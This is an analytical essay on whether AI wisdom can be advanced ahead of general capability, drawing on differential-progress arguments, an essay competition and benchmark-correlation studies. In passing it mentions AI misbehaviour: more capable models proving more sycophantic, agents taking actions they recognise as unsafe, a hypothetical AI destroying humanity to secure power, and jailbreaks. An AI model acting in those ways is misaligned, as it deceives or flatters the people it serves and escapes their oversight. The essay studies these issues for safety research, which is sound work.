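# Why speeding up AI wisdom ahead of AI capability depends on whether the two can be separated

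## Wisdom, capability and differential progress

Differential progress means speeding up a protective technology or skill relative to a dangerous one. Some AI researchers and funders apply the idea to AI systems, which they want to become wiser before gaining much more general capability. Wisdom here means roughly the judgment that avoids large mistakes, and general capability means whatever a model's performances on many different tasks have in common. The plan makes sense only if it is possible to improve judgment without improving everything else, and its supporters disagree about whether it is.

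### Differential progress

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) started from the premise that probably nobody can stop a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, but a ban on destructive self-replicating machines fails if even one escapes. But people have some influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics should be developed ahead of biological weapons.

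Bostrom also put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early. He granted that it carries dangers, but argued that people would have to face them eventually and that an early superintelligence could advise them on policy. His argument assumes that a very capable adviser gives good advice, which those who now want wisdom first are less sure of.

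Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later widened the idea from technologies to knowledge in general. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, quotes their definition in its entry on *differential intellectual progress*: "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this means that work on safety should outpace work on capability, so that the first superhuman systems are safe. Bostrom's paper had called a development neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally, at least when no especially responsible country is behind it. That is in tension with an argument in the entry, which is that building a safe AI takes both the know-how to make a powerful system and a theory of how to make it friendly, while building a dangerous one takes only the know-how. Faster chips and better algorithms therefore raise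 the risk even though they help both projects. If that is right, a project that makes models a little wiser and a lot more powerful could do net harm.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the principle for people who set research budgets and write regulation. Their model case is low-emission energy, which governments and companies advanced to limit the damage from fossil fuels. In their announcement, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept* (2022), they distinguish three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies reduce its risks without changing it, and substitutes deliver the same benefits with less danger. Wisdom in AI could be a safety technology if it improves an AI agent's own judgment, or a defensive one if an AI adviser talks a government out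 of a blunder and so protects people from the consequences of the risky technology.

Encryption is a clear example from outside AI. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, describes the threat from quantum computers in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. Once fully developed, these computers will crack nearly all current encryption. Cryptographers know this in advance, and the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put quantum-safe encryption in place before the machines become powerful enough. Few cases are more favourable, because the threat has one known cause, the remedy acts on it directly, and better encryption hardly helps anyone build a quantum computer.

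The approach suits wisdom in AI less well. Sandberg expects it to work best when a protective technology has mainly direct effects that people can assess by uncontroversial criteria. He expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose consequences are hard to predict and usually mixed. AI is clearly a general-purpose technology, and people disagree about what counts as wise. But he also thinks extra effort speeds up neglected fields most easily, which favours the plan because few people work on wisdom in AI.

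### Two definitions of wisdom

In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, announced with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on how machines might come to think well about novel, high-stakes situations. His working definition of wisdom was "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". His example of smart but unwise thinking was a plan in which each step is clever and follows well from the last, but the plan as a whole works against its original purpose. He also counted noticing a bad assumption built into an old set of concepts as wisdom. He used "philosophy" to mean looking for answers by thinking when nobody can observe them, and he left open whether wisdom and philosophy are one topic or two.

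*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) draws on human psychology to define wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which analytic techniques cannot solve. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake share no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, because the process behind it keeps changing, or because computing the best answer would take more resources than anyone has.

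People handle such problems on two levels. Object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, stories, analogies and formal tools like a medical risk score, produce candidate answers. There are many of these strategies, and they conflict. For example, "look before you leap" contradicts "he who hesitates is lost". So people also need metacognitive strategies, which are ways of managing their own thinking, to find missing information, choose between strategies that disagree, and check a conclusion before it does damage. In the paper's example, a cardiologist named Daphne shows intellectual humility by recognising that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether something unusual about this patient makes the colleague's expertise less useful, and eventually adopts his view.

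Cotton-Barratt defines wisdom by what it achieves, while Johnson and colleagues define it by how it works. The two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose a bridge collapses because an engineer made a mistake in a routine calculation. That is a large-scale error, so the thinking that would have prevented it looks wise by the competition's definition. For Johnson and colleagues, the calculation is a textbook problem, and they hold that nobody would need wisdom in a textbook world. In their example of a mother who settles her children's quarrel about money, the trade-off is intractable but the stakes are small, so settling it takes wisdom by their definition but not by the competition's.

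For decisions about AI, it seems better to define wisdom by the size of the mistakes it avoids, since those mistakes are why wisdom matters. Defining it by process has a practical advantage, though, because researchers can test a model for intellectual humility now, while the results of a grand strategy may take decades to appear. The risk is that a model learns to hedge and ask for other perspectives but still picks a disastrous plan.

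The competition drew 90 entries, and some of the best were attempts to define wisdom. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis gives an account close to that of Johnson and colleagues, describing wisdom as rules of thumb about rules of thumb, which predict what will happen to an agent who relies on a given way of thinking. Rudolf Laine, who won the largest prize, distinguishes between solving a problem by searching through the alternatives on the spot and solving it by drawing on a stock of past data and computation. A craftsman does the second when he follows a method refined over generations. Laine calls this "amortised optimisation" and thinks that much of wisdom depends on it.

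The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, was not persuaded. In his comments in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, he points out that people inherit harmful customs in the same way as useful ones. He argues that a tradition becomes wise to follow when someone has worked out, by reasoning that others can inspect, why it still deserves trust. This seems right for machines too. An AI system that gives deep-sounding advice but cannot show where the advice came from is a poor choice of adviser, however much experience went into the system.

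Defining wisdom as the avoidance of large mistakes also leaves out concern for others and for the common good. Johnson and colleagues note that most psychological models of wisdom treat this concern as central. A competent tyrant could lack it and still avoid what he himself considers large mistakes.

It is possible to take the target from one account and the hard cases from the other. Wisdom is then judgment that avoids large mistakes, especially on questions with no quick check on the answer. Nobody has shown that this is a single faculty, and it is safer to treat it as a bundle. Four parts of the bundle are distinct enough to study separately:

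- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. Of a hundred claims that a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, about eighty are true. It is the part of intellectual humility that researchers can most easily put a number on.
- Forecasting is the skill of putting good probabilities on events that have not happened yet. It takes calibration plus knowledge, since a forecaster who gives every coin toss 50% is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything.
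- Strategic insight is skill at choosing plans in large, contested, long-running situations. Laine thinks AI could help here by simulating how plans play out, but he sees one kind of strategic error that looks hard for AI to fix, which is working within the wrong paradigm from the start.
- Philosophical judgment is good reasoning where observation cannot settle the matter, or cannot settle it yet. Whether an AI system is conscious, and what anyone would owe it if it were, are questions of this type.

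The four differ in how soon mistakes show up. A researcher can check calibration immediately, using questions with known answers. Forecasts take weeks or years to resolve. A strategy can take decades, and by then so much else has changed that nobody can tell whether the plan was good or lucky. Some philosophical questions may never be resolved. Training and testing both depend on feedback, so there is little reason to expect the four to advance together or to be related to general capability in the same way.

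### General capability as one score

Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions or faults to repair in real software. Among the models built so far, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. This correlation was not inevitable, but it means that a single number can summarise much of what a model can do.

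The Epoch Capabilities Index is a current example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, computes it with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model receives one capability value, $C$. Each benchmark receives a difficulty, $D$, and a slope, $a$, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

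$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 73%, and a model two units above it about 88%. Epoch estimates all the values together, choosing the set that best fits the models' actual scores. An old model and a new one can therefore be compared on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. The zero point and unit size are conventions, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

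A score like this gives us a way to say when two systems are equally capable. The argument for wisdom needs one, because Cotton-Barratt worries about how wise a system is "for a given level of general smarts". But the score reflects only what its benchmarks test. Benchmarks have to be marked, so they consist mostly of tasks with answer keys and include very few questions whose answers can't be checked quickly. The index therefore leaves out most of what people call wisdom, which makes it worth comparing a system's wisdom against its score. It also means that a model's judgment could fall well behind its other abilities without affecting the score.

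### Why wisdom first

The case for speeding up AI wisdom rests on how fast AI could change the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the organisation Forethought, argues that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human research labour, it would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Decisions about the new technologies would also come closer together. People acquire judgment mostly by making mistakes and living through them, which takes time. They can't learn this way from mistakes they don't survive, which is why Bostrom listed the futility of trial and error among the marks of an existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Inherited judgment may also become less useful. In the summary that AI Impacts printed, Laine argues that accumulated experience counts for more when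 the world changes slowly, and he expects AI to speed up change. On that view, experience loses value just when the ability to act grows fastest.

Cotton-Barratt worries that both people and AI systems could act unwisely. A government might make a predictably foolish choice about AI because nothing in its experience resembles the situation, or might settle the legal status of AI systems on a mistaken theory of consciousness. An AI system could go wrong in the same two ways. His most extreme case is a system that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, regrets it. Such a system would have had the ability to act on that scale before it had the judgment to hold back. He declined to say which of these dangers is the most serious, saying that nobody has studied the area enough to be confident.

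Others in the competition went further than he did. Chris Leong, who won the third-largest prize, proposed aiming for a "wisdom explosion" by analogy with an intelligence explosion. Ruthenis expects human-level and superhuman AIs to be wise in any case, which would reduce the need for a campaign for wisdom. Cotton-Barratt raised the objection that automating wisdom is just AI capabilities work under another name, and answered "Maybe!". He conceded that wisdom is a kind of capability and that high performance probably requires much stronger general abilities than models had in 2024. But he thought that at any given level of those abilities, the capacity for wisdom might or might not keep up.

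## The argument, and the kind of separability it needs

If wisdom might fail to keep up with other abilities, as Cotton-Barratt suspects, people have a reason to worry. They need more than that before they have a reason to spend money on AI wisdom. Written out in full, the argument for doing so has four premises:

1. AI systems will become capable enough that bad judgment, whether theirs or their users', could do enormous damage.
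2. If nobody works on wisdom in particular, wisdom at that level of capability will fall short of what it takes to handle such systems safely.
3. Some feasible project would raise wisdom by more than the accompanying gain in general capability would have raised it anyway.
4. The extra wisdom would come in time, would influence the decisions that matter, and would be worth more than any harm from the capability that came with it.

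Someone who accepts all four has good reason to fund the project. Someone who rejects any of them would need a different argument.

The claim about damage is the least disputed, though people differ on how much of the danger from AI comes from bad judgment. Lukas Finnveden argues that the share is large in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" roughly means how people and institutions form beliefs. In his view, the vast majority of powerful people want neither human extinction nor a takeover by AI, so most of the risk of either comes from "unforced errors". If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of a takeover, his estimate of that risk would more than halve.

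People disagree more about whether wisdom will fall short by default. Ruthenis expects AIs to be wise anyway. But in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Wei Dai predicts that AI systems will by default reason too badly about philosophical questions to guide people well through the arrival of more advanced AI.

Although wisdom is itself a capability, raising it separately is not a contradiction, because a single skill can improve without much change in general capability. For example, programmers made chess engines stronger than any human player without making them better at anything else. Judgment is probably less self-contained than chess, because it draws on knowledge and reasoning of every kind, but how much less is an empirical question.

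Even excellent advice doesn't help if nobody can act on it. One reader of Dai's post replied that plenty of people already understand why building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but lack the means to coordinate everyone else. If that is right, a wiser adviser would mostly tell people what they already know. The objection seems strong for a race in which every competitor sees the danger and none can stop it alone. It is weaker if Finnveden is right that many powerful people underestimate the danger. Another reader hoped that an impartial AI system might find cooperative strategies and recommend them to everyone involved. If so, better judgment would help with coordination too.

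### Three senses of separability

Supporters of the plan believe that wisdom and capability can come apart, but there are several things they could mean by this.

Wisdom and capability are separable in the statistical sense if existing models with the same capability score can differ a lot in judgment. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) relies on this sense when it correlates safety benchmarks with a general capability score across dozens of models.

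Wisdom is causally separable from capability if some project can raise wisdom above the level that the same capability would have brought by default.

AI wisdom and AI capability are temporally separable if one arrives later than the other, for instance if AI systems can design new weapons several years before they can give sound advice about using them.

The plan depends on causal separability, because a funder deciding whether to pay for a project has to know what the project would change. Similarly, Finnveden thinks his distinctions between kinds of AI ability matter for decisions only if there are ways to accelerate one side relative to the other. Correlations and arrival dates are only evidence about whether such ways exist.

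Judgment and capability could be separable even if they are highly correlated across AI models. Faster cars tend to have better brakes because manufacturers design the two together, but a mechanic can still fit better brakes to a slow car. Likewise, judgment and capability may have risen together only because nobody had seriously tried to improve judgment alone.

A low correlation between wisdom and capability can also mislead. Suppose two models have the same capability score, but one gives much better advice and its developer has no idea why. The cause may be an accident of training that nobody could repeat. Wisdom would then vary separately from capability, but the difference would give funders no method to pay for. It would still show that a system with that capability score can have better judgment than the other model has, and researchers could compare the two to look for the cause.

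A difference in arrival dates doesn't show that wisdom and capability can be separated. Suppose AI systems can automate most AI research once they reach a capability score of 150, but can't give reliable strategic advice until they reach 160. Both abilities might still depend only on general capability, and then no project could bring the advice forward without bringing everything else forward too. The delay would make wisdom seem more urgent, but it wouldn't make wisdom easier to get.

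Supporters of the plan nonetheless hope to change the order in which capabilities arrive. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers a time when AI systems do much of the research and development, so that strong tools for working out what is true could appear in quick succession. The exact order may then matter a great deal, and the article recommends investing seriously in such tools before they become trivially cheap. This is good advice only if the investment would change the order, which is a causal claim.

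Finnveden gives four reasons why it might be possible to advance one kind of AI ability ahead of another. He contrasts using AI to understand the world, through forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy or philosophy, with using it to build things, such as software, robots or better AI. Builders typically get better feedback from experiments and can use precise mathematical models more often. Their work also divides more easily into specialised parts, while someone trying to understand a political crisis has to combine messy evidence from many fields. Builders also have less political bias to correct for. These differences suggest that the most useful methods for understanding may differ from those for building.

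Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to all four and concludes only that there may be some opportunities to advance one side over the other. That caution seems right. Ren and colleagues warn that intuitive arguments for treating a safety property as distinct from capability often meet equally convincing counterarguments. One counterargument here is that a system that can combine messy evidence from many fields would also be better at managing a research laboratory.

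He does name work that could put the idea into practice, such as scalable oversight, which is a set of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisor could not judge unaided. Builders mostly have good feedback already, so he expects these methods to help more on questions where feedback is poor. Another example is direct practice, in which researchers have models forecast events they have not seen, score the forecasts, and adjust the method. Either approach might improve general capability as much as it improves judgment. To find out, researchers would have to measure both before and after, and decide how much of the gain in judgment to attribute to the gain in capability.

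### A project's separate contribution

A simple model makes that comparison explicit. Suppose that researchers could put a system's wisdom on a numerical scale, $W$, as Epoch does for general capability, $C$. Suppose also that when nobody works on wisdom in particular, the two are related by a straight line:

$$W = a + bC$$

This line is the default path. The slope, $b$, is how much wisdom increases by default with each extra unit of capability. The constant, $a$, only sets where the line starts. The real path might well curve, but a straight line is close enough for small changes.

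Now suppose that a project raises a model's wisdom by $dW$ and its capability by $dC$. The extra capability would have brought $b \cdot dC$ of wisdom by itself, so the project's separate contribution is what remains:

$$S = dW - b \cdot dC$$

If $S$ is positive, the project has lifted the model above the default path. If $S$ is zero, the project has moved the model along the path, as ordinary progress would have. If $S$ is negative, the model is less wise than a model of its new capability would normally be, even if it is wiser than before.

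Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is 0.8. Project A raises wisdom by 0.30 and capability by 0.05, so its separate contribution is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. Project B raises wisdom by 0.40 and capability by 0.50, so its separate contribution is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. Project B's developers could truthfully announce a larger gain in wisdom, but all of that gain came from making the model more capable.

The idea behind the formula is older than the interest in AI wisdom. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and warned that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire. Ren and colleagues later called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Advertising project B as wisdom research would be much the same.

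The essay competition produced a case that may resemble project B. Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel argued that language models need a form of inference called cross-context deduction to do philosophy well, and they suggested ways to train it. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, enjoyed the essay but doubted that anyone should carry out the training. Her current guess, she said in comments for AI Impacts, was that success would advance dangerous capabilities by more than the benefit to philosophy could justify. She had no measurements, but she was weighing the gain in philosophy against the gain in dangerous capabilities, as the formula requires.

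The value of $b$ matters much more for some projects than for others. Project B's separate contribution would be 0.15 if $b$ were 0.5 instead of 0.8, and −0.10 if $b$ were 1. Project A's would stay between 0.25 and 0.275 over the same range. Probably no funder can estimate $b$ well yet, so funders have a reason to prefer projects with little capability spillover.

The default path can also eventually match a project's gains. Finnveden expects that a lot of work to improve AI judgment in the short run will stop mattering after a couple of years, either because greater computing power brings the same improvement or because companies with strong incentives and more resources do the work better. A project might improve today's model by 0.26 and make no difference to the model that replaces it. To judge a project's direct effect on later systems, funders need to know $S$ at the time when people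 rely on those systems for important decisions. That is harder to measure than $S$ today, so they have to guess.

Each part of wisdom may also have its own value of $b$, so an average over all the parts could be zero for a project that greatly improved one part and did nothing for the rest.

### How much wisdom is enough

The separate contribution shows whether a project beats the default path, but not whether the default path is good enough. For that, the model also needs the required wisdom $R(C)$, the level of judgment it takes to handle capability $C$ safely.

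Required wisdom probably rises with capability, and arithmetic from reliability engineering helps explain why. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines". A process that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. In general, a process with success probability $p$ has $-\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines. Suppose a system with two nines makes a hundred decisions a year that could each go badly wrong. On average, one will. If the system becomes more capable and people give it a thousand such decisions a year, it needs a third nine to keep the average at one failure a year. It needs more than three nines if each failure also does more damage.

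A single line between safe and unsafe is a simplification, though. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that some level of reliability is enough for ordinary risks, but they think no level is enough for existential risks, where even one failure is too many. For those, they think people should keep improving reliability, from 99.9% to 99.99% and beyond. The required level is therefore best understood as the point where the remaining danger is low enough to go ahead, and people will disagree about where that is.

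The shortfall in wisdom is $R(C) - W$. If required wisdom rises by $r$ for each unit of capability, a project changes the shortfall by

$$r \cdot dC - dW = (r - b) \cdot dC - S$$

A negative result means the shortfall shrinks. On the right-hand side, a positive separate contribution reduces the shortfall and a negative one increases it. The capability spillover increases the shortfall if required wisdom rises faster than default wisdom, and reduces it if required wisdom rises more slowly.

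The table adds a third invented project, called D because C already stands for capability. For D, $b$ stays at 0.8 and $r$ takes two values.

| Project | Gain in wisdom | Gain in capability | Separate contribution | Change in shortfall if r = 1.2 | Change in shortfall if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 | −0.24 | −0.275 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.13 | +0.03 | −0.25 |

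Project D has a positive separate contribution but still makes matters slightly worse when $r$ is 1.2, because the capability it adds requires more wisdom than the project supplies. So a positive $S$ is not enough to justify a project with a large spillover. The calculation assumes that the extra capability would not have arrived otherwise. If a rival would have produced it a month later, the project brings the danger forward by a month, which may do much less harm.

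What wisdom work can achieve depends on how these quantities compare. Suppose first that wisdom and capability are inseparable, so that no project has a positive $S$. If the default path also lies above the required level, wisdom work is redundant, because funders would get the required wisdom without paying for it. One reader of Dai's post took roughly this position, seeing no reason why AI systems would not "just breeze past" the level of strategic competence that Dai wanted.

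If the two are inseparable and the default path lies below the required level, work on wisdom is futile. The remedy has to be something else, such as slower growth in capability, tighter limits on what people let AI systems do, or a way to improve decisions without training wiser models. A funder who didn't recognise this could do harm. Every available project would resemble project B or do worse, and if required wisdom were rising faster than default wisdom, each apparent success would widen the shortfall.

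The plan makes most sense when wisdom is separable from capability and lags behind what is needed. Projects like A then provide something that ordinary progress would not have. Most people who advocate wisdom first believe this is the case.

A less encouraging possibility is that wisdom could in principle be raised separately, but nobody knows how. Dai fears that this is true of philosophy. He had long favoured making AI systems better at philosophical reasoning, but now thinks that this "may well be too hard", and has turned to strategic competence partly for that reason. One source of the difficulty, according to Forethought's 2026 article, is that people are poor judges, at the time, of whether a new way of framing a problem clarifies it or merely feels satisfying. A training process that rewards what people find helpful could therefore produce philosophy that is persuasive instead of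 true. If no known project can shorten the lag, spending on wisdom projects is useless for now, although it might still be worth paying researchers to look for a method that works.

Finally, default wisdom might start below the required level but rise faster with capability than the requirement. General progress would close the gap by itself. With $b$ at 0.8 and $r$ at 0.5, a shortfall of 0.3 disappears once capability has risen by one unit. Bostrom's hope that an early superintelligence could advise people on policy fits this case. Even project B would be worth having here, because its spillover helps.

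That would be a good outcome, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. First, until the gap closed, people would be using systems that were powerful but not yet wise enough, and wisdom work could make that period safer. Second, required wisdom may rise in jumps. A system that gains the ability to do something irreversible, such as releasing a pathogen, may suddenly need much better judgment. In practice, $r$ looks harder to estimate than $b$, because estimating $r$ means judging how much damage mistakes would do in situations that have never occurred.

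### The case for smart but unwise AI

Oscar Delaney won a runner-up prize in the essay competition for arguing against its premise. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, which AI Impacts published in summary, starts from a different conception of wisdom. He thinks wisdom is best understood as intuitive rather than carefully reasoned, since otherwise little distinguishes it from rationality or good thinking. Intuitions are easy to communicate but hard to justify, so the listener has to take them on faith.

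Delaney considers this dangerous in early AGI, meaning the first AI systems with roughly human abilities in most areas. He thinks it very important that such systems be transparent, so that a human can check the justification for any action they propose. He therefore thinks developers should prefer smart AIs that reason carefully to "inscrutable wisdom-nugget dispensing AIs". He admits that he may be shifting the goalposts, but he sees a problematic assumption in the organisers' concepts.

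Part of the disagreement is about what "wisdom" means. If wisdom is judgment that avoids large mistakes, a system that shows its reasoning may well be the wiser one, because people can catch its errors before acting on them. Nguyen liked that the essay questioned the competition's premise. But Nguyen thought a more complete version would have asked what the organisers found appealing about wisdom, and whether some related property was worth promoting in AI after all.

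Once the verbal point is set aside, Delaney's advice depends on the same premise as the advice he opposes, which is that wisdom and capability can be separated. He wants developers to improve careful reasoning without also producing systems that rely on intuitive judgment. If intuition inevitably grew along with reasoning, nobody could build the smart but unwise system he recommends, just as nobody could raise wisdom first if it always grew in step with capability.

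His version of the premise may be easier to satisfy, because it is usually easier to leave a skill undeveloped than to develop it separately. But the way language models work gives some reason to doubt this. Laine describes them as products of amortised optimisation, the stored learning that he thinks much of wisdom depends on. On this description, a model draws on something like intuition at every step of its careful reasoning, because it has to pick out the relevant considerations before it can set them out for anyone to check.

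Checking has limits as well. Someone who checked Cotton-Barratt's clever but self-defeating plan step by step might approve it. To reject it, they would have to consider the plan as a whole and remember its purpose, which takes wisdom of their own. Delaney's proposal is therefore safest when people can judge the question well themselves, which they are least likely to be able to do in the new situations that prompted the competition.

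In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong takes nearly the opposite view of which quality to push. He compares an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves its own intelligence and uses the gain to improve it again, with a wisdom explosion, in which the same thing happens with wisdom, preferably in a group of cooperating organisations made up of both people and AI systems. Leong expects an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe because capabilities spread through open-source work, publication and espionage, and the reckless benefit most, since careful people need time to work out how to act.

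He expects pursuing wisdom to be safer, partly because it probably has fewer side effects on capability. Reckless people are also less likely to want wisdom, and would find it harder to start pursuing it, since starting takes some wisdom. If they did gain wisdom, they might see their own foolishness. These claims depend heavily on what wisdom includes. If it leaves out concern for others, a competent tyrant would have good reason to want it, and it might not make him kinder.

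Leong's most important claim for separability is that a wisdom explosion might need only relatively weak base models, the systems developers build on. If so, it could come before an intelligence explosion. He argues that the wisest people we know aren't all exceptionally intelligent. He also concedes in a note that OpenAI's o1 model makes an early wisdom explosion less likely, because it suggests a larger role for the computation a model uses while working on an answer.

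The comparison with wise people is weaker than it looks because the evidence is statistical and covers only a narrow range of ability. Even people of ordinary intelligence have a great deal of general ability, including language, memory, practical knowledge and an understanding of other people. Among people who have these abilities, wisdom may depend little on how much more able they are, but a system that lacks many of them may be unable to become wise. A better test of Leong's claim would be to train a weak model specifically for judgment and compare it with a stronger model that had no such training.

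## How to test whether a quality moves independently of capability

Training models specially for judgment is expensive, so it makes sense to begin with existing models and check whether the more capable ones also have better judgment. If they do, the two may be hard to separate. Ren and colleagues examined safety benchmarks this way in 2024, and anyone with a test for some part of wisdom can reuse their method. The models they studied are now far out of date, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

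### From benchmark scores to a correlation

The study analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately. A base model has learned only to predict text. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. All were open models of the time, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

The researchers tested each model on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (a wide range of academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then rescaled each column to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores would not count for more than the others.

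The next step, principal component analysis, turns each row into one number. It finds the weights that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the spread. The resulting score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'. Among chat models, it ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

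The same models then took a safety benchmark, and the researchers flipped its scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. To compare safety with capability they used Spearman's correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. With $n$ models and no ties, if $d_i$ is the gap between model $i$'s rank on one measure and its rank on the other, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

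Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by 1 for four of the models and match for the other, so the squared differences add up to 4, and $\rho$ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The paper would report this as a capabilities correlation of 80% for the safety benchmark.

### What counts as high

Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons that help interpret a correlation of 80%. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average among chat models. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near these values is about as distinct from capability as one capability benchmark is from another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

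The 67.5% figure is slightly too low a baseline, however, because it comes from comparing single benchmarks with each other. A capabilities correlation compares a benchmark with a combined score, which is less noisy and so tends to produce higher correlations. The twelve capability benchmarks' own correlations with the combined score are a closer comparison. They ranged from 61.5% for MATH, a set of competition problems, to 89.7% for MedQA, though they are slightly inflated because each benchmark is part of the score.

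Around half the safety benchmarks turned out to be highly correlated with capability. Four of the tests come close to some part of wisdom:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation, chat models | Correlation, base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI (utility score) | Avoiding harm to others in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
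| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −65.6% |

Among chat models, scores on ETHICS correlated more strongly with the capability score than scores on MATH did, even though MATH was part of the capability score. Ren and colleagues also concluded that TruthfulQA mostly measured accuracy in chat models, despite its reputation as a test of honesty.

The −66.8% correlation for sycophancy is far from independence, and means that the more capable models were fairly reliably the more sycophantic ones. Ren and colleagues call negative correlations like this low, which makes sense for their purpose, because no company could pass off a more capable model as progress on sycophancy. But since this part of judgment got worse by default as capability rose, a project that merely kept sycophancy constant in a stronger model would have achieved something. The MACHIAVELLI result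 is weaker evidence, since scores on that test barely changed from model to model and the ranking rests on small differences.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

Ren and colleagues suggest that the pattern may arise because ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do. More capable models know more about almost everything, including morality, but they don't necessarily act on that knowledge.

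The distinction matters for wisdom. Suppose an AI adviser can tell that a minister's plan will fail but praises it because the minister likes it. More general capability wouldn't help, because the adviser already has the knowledge it needs to judge the plan well, but training it to be willing to disagree might help.

Ren and colleagues warn, though, that such intuitive distinctions, especially without empirical testing, "should never be relied upon or taken seriously". Their results give a reason for the warning. People make similar arguments for treating all kinds of resistance to hostile inputs as distinct from capability, yet the correlation with capability was 81.5% for ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky language questions, and −31.4% for jailbreaks, prompts that people had written to get around models' safeguards.

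Whether truthfulness appears separate from capability on TruthfulQA can also depend on how answers are scored, even with the same questions and models. When chat models wrote their own answers and a judge scored only whether they were true, the correlation with capability was 32.8%. When the answers also had to be informative, it was 72.9%. A model that replies "I have no comment" to every question does well when only truth is scored, but badly when answers must also be informative.

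More recent work has found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, don't always act on what they know. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that on several benchmarks agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. This supports the distinction between knowledge and behaviour, but it doesn't show that every test of behaviour will be independent of capability.

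### Newer models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It tested 53 chat models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. The ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, which agrees with the 2024 result. The paper classified TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark from the start. A group of three tests that included sycophancy had a strong negative correlation with capability, but part of that correlation came from how another of the three is scored, since it gives models lower scores for knowledge useful for building weapons. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after it.

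Desai and colleagues also found that the correlation between two benchmarks can depend more on whether they share a scoring format than on whether they are meant to test the same concept. In a regression that included both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. A multiple-choice test of wisdom might therefore correlate with capability partly because most capability benchmarks also have fixed answers, and an essay test marked by another AI model might look independent of capability because of the marking.

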